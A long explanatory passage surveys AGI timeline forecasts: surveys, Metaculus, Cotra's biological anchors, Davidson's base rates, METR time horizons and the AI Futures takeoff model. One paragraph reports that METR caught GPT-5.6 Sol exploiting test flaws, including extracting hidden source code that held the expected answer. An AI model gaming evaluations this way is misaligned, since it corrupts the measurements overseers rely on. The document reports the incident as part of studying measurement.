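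Bouchard made another complaint that the correction does not address. Even the slow scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher in some modern homes, so panelists who expected less progress still had to choose "slow". Reading three ambitious descriptions in a row may also have made ambitious outcomes seem more likely.

The AGI question of 2026 is less vulnerable, because panelists gave the probability that a majority would agree, not the size of the vote. The dates of 2047 and 2050 can therefore be used as rough forecasts of AGI, allowing for the time the panel might take to decide.

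### What economists expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) put a similar set of scenarios to 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The questionnaire took eight hours on average, and economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour. About 3% of the 4,866 experts invited completed it. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than the people invited. Reweighting their answers by experience and region had little effect on the results.

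The study has no median date for AGI. Participants instead judged what AI would be capable of by the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
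- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world.

An ability counts only if AI can do the job as cheaply and reliably as people do today. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters gave the slow scenario 45.0% and the rapid one 12.6%, while the public gave the slow scenario 40.8% and the rapid one 18.1%.

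Participants judged which scenario a panel of experts would call the best match, so the 14% chance of the rapid scenario includes worlds that fall somewhat short of its description but are closer to it than to the moderate one. Even so, the economists in this study do not dismiss the possibility of very capable AI by 2030, since 14% is a substantial probability for something that includes physical work and could be only four years away.

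They expect such AI to change the economy much less than many AI researchers would predict. The table gives the median forecasts of annual growth in US gross domestic product (GDP), first overall and then assuming the rapid scenario comes true.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
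| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Growth had averaged 2.4% in the five years to 2025. The overall forecasts are close to this, partly because the rapid scenario has a probability of only 14%, so an extra percentage point of growth in that scenario raises the overall expectation by just 0.14 points. But economists' growth forecast for the rapid scenario is also modest. The United States grew at rates close to 3.5% after the Second World War, and an economy growing at 3.5% doubles in 20 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%. Economists explained their forecasts by citing slow adoption, an ageing population, infrastructure bottlenecks and the way earlier general-purpose technologies spread.

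The economists were less sure about the rapid scenario than about the economy in general. In that scenario, the median economist's 80% range for growth in 2045–49 ran from 1% to 7%. They expected more disruption in the labour market, with the share of adults in work or looking for it falling from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, or some 10 million jobs, to AI. Karger and colleagues calculate that experts disagree about the long-run economy mostly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to it, and less because they disagree about how soon such AI will arrive. It would therefore be a mistake to infer a date for human-level AI from an economist's growth forecast.

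### Groups that expect AGI sooner

Metaculus, the volunteer forecasting site, has the longest continuous record for a single AGI question. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, tracks how the median forecast has changed. In 2020 the median was about 50 years away. By the end of October 2022 it had moved up to 2040, according to Hadshar, and by early 2025 to about 2031. Forecasters then pushed it back by two years. In February 2026 the forecasters, who have made nearly 2,000 predictions between them, gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033.

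Volunteers can join and leave the site freely, so part of this shift could come from a change in who was forecasting. People who forecast AGI on Metaculus also tend to be unusually interested in AI, which 80,000 Hours considers a weakness of the forecast. But the median date moved more than 30 years earlier, which is too large a change to dismiss, and the shift began well before ChatGPT.

For the question to resolve, an AI must meet four conditions, one of which is general robotic ability. This makes the target too hard in one respect, because an AI could do every remote job in the economy and still fail for lack of a capable robot. The target is too easy in other respects, because the conditions do not include carrying out long projects or having new scientific ideas. An AI could in principle meet all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The tournament's definition of advanced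 AI had no robotics requirement, although 80,000 Hours treats the two definitions as the same. The superforecasters' date of 2060 was therefore for a target easier in this respect than the one Metaculus forecasters then expected by 2040.

People who lead work on AI safety gave the same median as Metaculus. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting about risks to humanity's survival, asked attendees for the year by which AGI was 50% likely to exist. They defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people, and told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. The median was 2033 among the 59 respondents who agreed to publication. Half of their answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and none was later than 2045.

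This range is far narrower than LEAP's 2039 to 2065, but the two measure different things. The leaders' range shows how much their medians differed from one another, whereas LEAP's shows how unsure a typical expert is. People who all give a median of 2033 may each still think 2060 is quite possible.

The safety leaders are also heavily selected. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to make a career of preventing its dangers, and is unlikely to attend such a meeting. The safety leaders' definition is close to full automation of labour, for which AI researchers gave 2116 in 2023. The safety leaders left out the hardest tenth of jobs and answered more than two years later, but it is hard to believe these differences explain the 83-year gap between the two forecasts.

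The most recent change comes from Sentinel, a forecasting group that watches for global catastrophes. Croxton (2026) reported in November, in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, that Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, amid signs that AI is speeding up research and could set off a runaway loop. The AI Futures Project also shortened its forecasts that month.

LEAP's experts answered half a year before Sentinel's revision, and some might give earlier dates now. But new evidence cannot explain most of the gap between LEAP and the groups with shorter timelines, because the safety leaders gave 2033 two months before LEAP's experts gave 2050, and for a target that included physical jobs. The choice of respondents probably affected the forecasts more than the survey date did.

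The table collects the dates from each group. The economists' study has a probability for 2030 in place of a median year.

| Group | Asked | Target | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | To October 2022 | Advanced AI (four tests, no robotics) | 2060 |
| Tournament domain experts | To October 2022 | Advanced AI (four tests, no robotics) | 2046 |
| Metaculus | October 2022 | AGI (four conditions, including robotics) | 2040 |
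| Economists | October 2025 – February 2026 | Rapid scenario is the best match for 2030 | None (14% chance on average) |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | AGI (four conditions, including robotics) | 2033 |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AI able to automate over 90% of roles | 2033 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree AGI exists, if before 2100 | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree AGI exists, if before 2100 | 2047 |
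| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |

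## How do estimates from computing power and historical base rates reach a date?

Most forecasters in these surveys and tournaments gave their dates as overall judgements. Two researchers at Open Philanthropy instead calculated a date from inputs that anyone can inspect and change. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI and when somebody could afford it. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Davidson deliberately ignored how AI works and asked how often comparable research efforts succeed. Cotra's median was 2050, while Davidson gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2100.

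### The biological anchors

Cotra asked when a developer could first afford to train a single model that would be transformative once many copies were running. She measured training in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. The largest training run at the time, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and cost around $4.6 million.

Nobody knows how much computation a transformative model would need. Cotra reasoned that the human brain is an existing example of general intelligence, so the computation that went into producing it might indicate how much an AI would need. That computation can be counted in several ways, such as over the one lifetime in which a brain matures or over the hundreds of millions of years in which it evolved. Cotra used six estimates, or anchors, and gave each a weight. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists these medians,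 all of which assume the algorithms of 2020.

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network with the brain's processing power, horizon of 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The brain's processing power, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
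| Neural network, medium horizon | As above, horizon of 1,000 to 1 million seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | As above, horizon of 1 million to 1 billion seconds | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

The horizon in the table is roughly how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. Reading a sentence may be enough when the task is to answer a question about it, but the results of running a laboratory could take months. Cotra's range runs from one second to about 32 years, and she called the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in the report.

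Most of the anchors also need a figure for the brain itself. Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 how much computing power would match the brain at cognitive tasks, and Davidson gives his median as 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Thirty years contain about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain's computation up to adulthood is

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

That is only about three times what GPT-3 used. Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor is 10,000 times higher. One reason is that machines tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. Another is that if the requirement were very low, systems that already existed would have had a good chance of being transformative, and they were not.

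For the neural network anchors, the calculation is

C = F × H × D

where F is the computation a model does while processing as much data as a person takes in per second, H is the horizon in seconds, and D is the number of examples it learns from. Carlsmith's estimate sets F, and it also affects D. Cotra assumed that a model's number of parameters N (the adjustable values that training sets) is proportional to F, and that D grows as N⁰·⁸. If the brain does ten times as much computation as Carlsmith's median, these anchors therefore rise by a factor of 10 × 10⁰·⁸, or about 63. The evolution anchor depends much less on the human brain, because Cotra gave the average ancestor the nervous system of a nematode worm.

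### From a requirement to a year

Training becomes affordable in the first year t for which

S(t) × P(t) × A(t) ≥ R

Here S is the number of dollars a developer will spend on one training run, P is the FLOP a dollar buys, A is the efficiency of algorithms compared with 2020, and R is the requirement from the anchors. Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that this amount would double every 2.5 years. She assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. She also assumed that spending would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double about every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP, a share she based on the Manhattan and Apollo projects.

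A simplified version for 2050 shows how these trends combine. By then a dollar buys 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. One per cent of an American economy that has grown by 3% a year is about $500 billion. If algorithms double in efficiency every three years, they are about 1,000 times better than in 2020. The product is

(5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10²⁰) × 10³ = 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP

This is more than the medium-horizon median but well short of the long-horizon one. If each anchor were a single number, the affordable amount would cover anchors with 60% of the weight, but Cotra's anchors are wide distributions, and her full model gives probabilities of 8% by 2030, about 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. She rounded the median date to 2050. She also thought the model's probabilities were too high for early dates, because of obstacles such as regulation, and too low for late dates, because researchers would eventually find other routes.

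The estimated date is sensitive to the assumed trends in spending and the price of computation. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, kept Cotra's computing requirement but used the trends that superforecasters predicted in the 2022 tournament. They expected the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years and spending on the largest run to double only every 8.4 years, starting from $35 million in 2024. The median date moved from 2050 to about 2090, mostly because of the slower growth in spending. But by 2023 the most expensive known run had cost more than the superforecasters predicted for the end of 2024, which is a reason to distrust the later date.

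### Cotra's 2022 revision

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median to 2040 and raised her probability of arrival by 2036 from 15% to 35%.

The most important reason was that she lowered the bar for "transformative". In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because such a system could speed up the rest. Some of the ten-year shift therefore comes from a change in the event she was forecasting.

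The lower bar also weakened the case for long horizons. Cotra had given them weight mainly because she thought a transformative model must learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do, and that training this ability would take many long episodes. She had seen little evidence that such training now needed less computing power. But she now thought an AI could transform AI research without learning so efficiently, since there is plenty of code to train on and experiments give quick feedback. She gave explicit weight to a new anchor, a language model like GPT-3 scaled up to roughly the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one second.

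Another reason was that her 2020 figure for how much computing a dollar buys was nearly ten times too low. This was because better chips were available, large companies pay less than the public rental price, and developers had learned to use more of each chip's capacity. In the simplified calculation above, a tenfold correction brings the date forward by about four years.

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that training data should grow in proportion to N, not to N⁰·⁸. This raises the computing requirement in Cotra's framework, which bases the model's size on the brain, because a model of that size now needs more data. One reader argued instead that if models had been too large for their data, a model much smaller than the brain might match human performance. The same finding can therefore make the forecast date later or earlier, depending on whether the forecaster holds the model's size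 or its performance fixed.

Cotra also acknowledged social pressure. For two years she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and hardly ever that they were too short, although most economists and machine-learning researchers would probably have said they were too short.

### What the critics said

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method in an essay subtitled *The Trick That Never Works*. *Bio Anchors*, an account of the dispute, highlights his arguments that the brain was the wrong thing to measure and that AI would advance through unpredictable changes of method, which no steady trend in efficiency can capture. He read Cotra's approach as implying that algorithms had become only about 50 times more efficient since before deep learning, the training of many-layered networks that modern AI is based on. If so, researchers should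 have been able to match any AI system of 2021 by using the old methods with 50 times the computing power.

The usual reply, which *Moore's Law* sets out, is that every new method uses less computation to do something that was already possible. A program could in principle play perfect Go by searching every possible game, so any better Go program is a gain in efficiency, and Cotra had allowed for such gains. This answers the objection that the model has no place for new methods, but it doesn't show that the next gain will be as small or as regular as those in the trend.

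In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms but still finds the method useful for setting limits on the date. Training one enormous model is a brute-force approach, and if somebody finds a cleverer one, transformative AI could arrive before the date estimated for brute force. On this view, Yudkowsky's second argument is a reason to expect AI earlier than Cotra did, as Yudkowsky himself did.

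Other critics accepted the framework but questioned the inputs. Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, argued that the model mostly repackaged an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, and pointed out that the algorithmic forecast rested on very little research. Marius Hobbhahn, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, objected that Cotra had entered the halving times for hardware prices and algorithms as fixed numbers. The final distribution therefore left out the uncertainty about them and was too narrow.

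An enthusiastic reader of the 2020 draft compared it to a climate model and said it can accommodate almost any view. Someone who thinks data is the bottleneck, for example, can raise the requirement. This makes the framework useful for locating disagreements, but it also means the date comes almost entirely from the numbers people put in. Sarma and colleagues report that models of this kind now centre on the 2030s, and recommend that independent groups test them as rigorously as climate and economic models.

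### The assumptions against events

Some of those numbers can now be checked. The Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) draws on John Crox's 2025 comparison of them with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra's forecasts of spending and hardware prices were fairly close, so she more or less foresaw the data-centre boom. But she badly underestimated progress in algorithms. She expected their efficiency to grow by about 30% a year, but it roughly tripled each year.

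Cotra had relied mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to reach a fixed standard of image recognition fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow task like image recognition. Later research found that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks, where easy gains remain, than on tasks that AI already does well. Her adjustment therefore went in the wrong direction. Even 16 months would have been too slow, because if efficiency triples every year, the computation needed halves in under eight months. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

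Combining all the trends, Astral Codex Ten estimates that effective computation was expected to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year and actually grew by a factor of 10.7. The medium-horizon anchor is 10¹¹ times the size of GPT-3's training run. Starting from 2020, growth of that size would take about 20 years at the expected rate and less than 11 at the actual rate. Cotra's own date was later than 2040 because she expected growth to slow after 2025. In 2023, Davidson extended her model to include AI's help with AI research. When Crox put the measured rates into this extended model, the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

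The new date assumes that very fast growth continues until the end of the decade. It also relies on the same anchors, which nobody can check until a transformative model exists. Astral Codex Ten argues that the short-horizon anchor is already ruled out, because AI can do most tasks that take people seconds and has moved on to tasks that take hours. But that measures the tasks a trained model can complete, whereas Cotra's horizon describes the feedback a model needs during training. A model that learned from short examples may still manage long tasks. In any case, keeping only the middle anchor barely changes the model's date.

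### A base rate for AGI

Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year a workshop at Dartmouth College founded AI as a field. Each year this person learned how much effort had gone into AI research and that AGI had not yet arrived. Davidson asked what chance this person should give, in 2021, to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

The simplest method treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Laplace's rule of succession estimates that chance, starting from the assumption that every possible value is equally likely. After 64 years without AGI, it gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance over the next 16 years. But the rule would also have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten, which is absurdly high for an ambitious project.

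Davidson kept the structure and lowered the starting point. Let the first trial have a chance of 1/k, where Laplace's rule has 1/2. Each failure is evidence that the task is hard, and with Davidson's preferred setting for how fast to learn from failure, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is

1/(k + n)

The next trial therefore fails with probability (k + n − 1)/(k + n). If it does fail, n goes up by one, and the same expression gives the trial after that. The probability that m more trials all fail is

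(k + n − 1)/(k + n) × (k + n)/(k + n + 1) × … × (k + n + m − 2)/(k + n + m − 1)

Each denominator cancels the numerator that follows it. Only the first numerator and the last denominator remain, so the chance of at least one success is

P = 1 − (k + n − 1)/(k + n + m − 1)

With k = 300, the 64 failures up to 2020 and the 16 trials up to 2036, this is

P = 1 − 363/379 ≈ 4.2%

Davidson chose a first-trial chance of 1/300, which gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving within a century of research. He based it on several classes of comparable events. The most relevant were ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successes, with a median time to completion of 75 years, then allowed for the failures that such a list leaves out. Mathematicians have resolved well-known conjectures at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year, which suggested a higher chance. Davidson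 considered all these arguments fairly weak and favoured a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

### Start dates and units

A forecaster could start counting failures from another date, such as 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, or around 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols. The table gives the chance of AGI by 2036 when each trial is a calendar year.

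| Start of trials | First-trial chance 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 1650 | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 5000 BC | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |

The start date matters little if k is large, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure. The bottom row is misleading because it gives a year of the Bronze Age the same weight as a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted the years by technological progress, the figure for 1/300 rose from 0.22% to 3.1%.

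The unit makes more difference. A switch from years to months would have little effect if k rose in proportion, but a unit tied to research effort speeds up when the effort grows. Davidson tried counting each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as a trial. He assumed that a typical field grows by 4.3% a year, and AI by about 11%. A year of AI research then contains about 2.5 times as many trials as a typical year. In units of typical years, the 64 failures become 159 and the next 16 trials become 40, so

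P = 1 − 458/498 ≈ 8%

Counting increases in the computation used for the largest training run raises the chance further. In one version, Davidson started the count at 10²¹ FLOP, enough to run a brain for two weeks at Carlsmith's rate, and assumed even odds of AGI by 10⁴¹, Cotra's figure for evolution. The distance to even odds is 20 factors of ten. GPT-3 had covered about 2.5 of them, and cheaper chips and a $100 million budget would add about 3.3 by 2036. For very small trials the formula becomes the new distance divided by the total:

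3.3/(20 + 2.5 + 3.3) ≈ 13%

With a budget of $100 billion, the probability is 22%. Davidson's central estimate across several versions was 15%. The versions based on biological figures use numbers from Cotra and Carlsmith, so they are not independent of Cotra's forecast.

Davidson then combined the three units, gave a 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible, and reduced the weight of any version that had predicted AGI before 2020. This gave an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, about twice the calendar-year figure. Other plausible inputs gave probabilities from 1% to 18%.

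A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the method, called it useless because a "first trial" of AGI has no clear meaning. Davidson agrees that research is not really a series of independent attempts with a constant chance of success, but argues that the answer depends on the inputs rather than the form of the model. When he modelled AGI as a sequence of steps, the yearly chance began much lower, but after about 50 years it was within a factor of two of the simple model's. This is a good answer to the complaint about trials, but the choice of k remains a matter of judgement. In the calendar-year version, varying k within Davidson's preferred range moves the result from 1.5% to 8.9%.

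### Why the base rate gives later dates

The two reports gave fairly close probabilities for 2036, with 15% from Cotra in 2020 and 8% from Davidson, but for 2100 they gave 78% and 20%. Their definitions differ, but their methods explain more of the gap. In Cotra's model, an anchor's condition is met once developers can afford the computation it requires, and by 2100 they can afford most of the anchors. In Davidson's method, each failed trial lowers the chance that the next will succeed, so the cumulative probability rises more and more slowly. With k = 300 and yearly trials, the chance of AGI does not reach 50% until 2383.

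Cotra's approach leaves out obstacles that more computing power would not remove. A developer might be able to afford the training run but lack suitable data or be forbidden to start, and Cotra did not model wars or deliberate slowdowns. The base rate includes such obstacles indirectly, because the past projects behind it also met unplanned delays. But it excludes any evidence of how close researchers are to AGI. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the calendar-year calculation has 70 failures and ten trials left before 2036, and the chance falls from 4.2% to 2.6%, however much AI has progressed since 2020. Davidson meant the figure as a starting point, to be revised in light of what AI systems can do.

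## How do extrapolations of AI's measured performance reach dates a few years away?

A newer group of forecasters starts from what AI systems can already do, which Davidson's starting point leaves out. They measure how well successive models perform, fit a trend, decide what level of performance would be enough to replace people, and work out when the trend will reach it. Their dates are usually less than ten years away. The most influential of these forecasts started from METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI can complete.

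### METR's time horizon

METR proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The main figure is the horizon at a 50% success rate. The horizon is based on how long tasks take a person, not how long the AI works on them.

To find it, METR first timed people with relevant expertise on software and AI research tasks. It then ran each model about eight times on every task and, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, fitted a logistic curve to the results. If a task takes a person h hours, the model's chance of success is

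p(h) = 1 / (1 + e^(b·log₂(h/H)))

where H is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is much shorter. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

Between 2019 and early 2025, the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. It has since grown faster. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's fit for the period after 2023 gives a doubling time of about 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, while doubling every four months multiplies it by eight.

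The measurements became less precise as the horizons grew. When METR (2026) updated its tasks in January, 31 of them took people eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon. The next models' horizons were beyond the range of METR's tasks. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated from other scores that Claude Mythos would have a 50% horizon of around 40 hours, but METR's longest task takes 30 hours.

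Cheating also complicates these measurements. In June, METR (2026) detected GPT-5.6 Sol exploiting flaws in the tests more often than any other public model it had run in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

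### From a horizon to a date

Take an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours in April 2026, which is roughly where the recent trend puts it two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Suppose that AI will be able to do all of a company's coding once the horizon reaches one work-year, or 2,000 hours. The number of doublings still to come is

log₂(2,000 / 1.5) ≈ 10.4

At four months each, they take about 41 months and end in late 2029.

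A more cautious forecaster might require three work-years and expect a doubling every 5.5 months. The 12 doublings needed would then take 66 months, until late 2031. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project used these values until April 2026, then switched to the other pair. The slower doubling accounts for about 16 months of the two-year difference, and the longer requirement accounts for the rest.

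Both calculations assume that every doubling takes equally long. If each one takes a fixed fraction r of the time the last one took, and the first takes d months, then n doublings take

T = d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If the first doubling takes 4 months (d = 4) and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before (r = 0.9), the horizon reaches one work-year in about 27 months, in mid-2028. The total time T never exceeds d/(1 − r), which is 40 months here, however many doublings occur, so the horizon would become infinite in August 2029.

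| 80% horizon required | Doublings from 1.5 hours | Every 4 months | Every 5.5 months | 4 months at first, then each 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 6.8 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 | End of 2027 |
| One work-year | 10.4 | Late 2029 | Early 2031 | Mid-2028 |
| Three work-years | 12.0 | Spring 2030 | Late 2031 | Autumn 2028 |
| 100 work-years | 17.0 | End of 2031 | Early 2034 | Early 2029 |

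The rows cover the range that Kokotajlo considered in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), where he was unsure whether a month would be enough or 100 years would be needed. This choice moves the date by several years if doubling is steady and by about one year if it accelerates, but in the accelerating case the date depends almost entirely on the assumed acceleration.

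The case for acceleration is theoretical. If AI will one day outperform people on tasks of every length, its horizon will then be infinite, which steady doubling can never reach. This is a reasonable argument that growth must eventually speed up, but it doesn't show when or by how much. Early evidence went against fast acceleration. METR measured GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes in August 2025, and a commenter replying to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, pointed out that the accelerating curve from *AI 2027* reached four hours by the end of that year.

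Kokotajlo expects acceleration at some point, but in December 2025 he was inclined to think the recent speed-up was not the start of it. Progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, including some that should not show this kind of acceleration. Companies had also begun to devote far more computing power to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and they cannot keep increasing that share as fast once it is most of their total. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. That finding is equally consistent with a one-off change of method and with continuing acceleration.

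### AI that speeds up AI research

Extending a trend line also means assuming that whatever produced past progress will continue to grow as before. Shortages of chips, money or electricity could slow progress, while AI could speed it up by doing some of the research.

Davidson's takeoff model, the 2023 extension of Cotra's, was an early attempt to calculate the second effect. It split AI research into many tasks that AI gradually takes over. Its central quantity, effective compute, is the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. As effective compute rises, AI automates more of these tasks, and the extra research improves the algorithms, which raises effective compute further.

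How strong the loop is depends on how quickly researchers run out of easy improvements. Growth economists often write the rate of progress as

g = c × R^λ / A^β

where R is the amount of research, A is the efficiency already achieved, and c, λ and β are positive constants. If AI permanently doubles the amount of research, progress speeds up at first but gradually falls back towards its old rate, because A rises sooner and further gains get harder. To keep progress fast, AI's contribution has to keep growing.

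The AI Futures Model uses the same loop, but its original version used METR's time horizon instead of Cotra's comparison with the brain. Its main inputs are the human workforce and the computing power for training and experiments. AI adds to these by writing code, which lets a company run experiments sooner, and by supplying "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them.

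The first stage of the model ends with the Automated Coder. In the second, AI's research taste rises to that of the best human researcher, producing the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Coding then matters less, because computing power limits how fast the company can run experiments. In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. This becomes an explosion if AI's taste improves faster than good ideas get harder to find. Under the December 2025 settings of Eli Lifland, another author, each doubling of AI's contribution took 20% longer than the one before in the median case, if only taste improved. The doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations.

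The project runs the model many times, varying the inputs within ranges, and the results form a probability distribution. It bases some of the ranges on data and describes the others as intuitive guesses.

### How the dates moved

The table gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians after they adjusted for what their models leave out. A "superhuman coder" is a somewhat more demanding target than an Automated Coder, and an SAR normally comes later than either.

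| Published | Target | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (*AI 2027*) | Superhuman coder | 2028 (for AGI) | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

The December 2025 forecast gave later dates more because of repairs to the model than because of new evidence about AI. With Lifland's median settings, the old model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder and the new one gave December 2031. About two of those five years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. The old model assumed that a doubling of research speed would last forever, ignoring the fall in g described above, and had a bug that exaggerated early speed-ups. Slower growth in computing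 power and staff, limits on experiments, and revised estimates of the horizon trend each added about a year.

The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again in April 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that METR's revised tasks and three new models had shown faster growth, so Kokotajlo and Lifland cut their doubling times from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change depended on his judgement of what a horizon means, which METR's data could not settle.

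By August the authors wanted to rely less on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways of dating the Automated Coder, from AI companies' revenue and from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 and would have to reach 20, with a doubling every five months, which gives

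log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) × 5 ≈ 21 months

or May 2028. The result depends on a number that nobody has measured well. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an April survey, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2. Starting from 4, the same formula gives September 2027, and starting from 1.04 it gives spring 2030.

Kokotajlo found it striking that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him similar dates. But he chose the settings for all three, so they are not independent forecasts. Using the same model, Kokotajlo gave the Automated Coder a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030, while his co-author Lifland's 90% date was 2070. These forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

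### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

The main evidence for the November revision came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied the company's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were close to 1.3 or 3.

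The published calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Either the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

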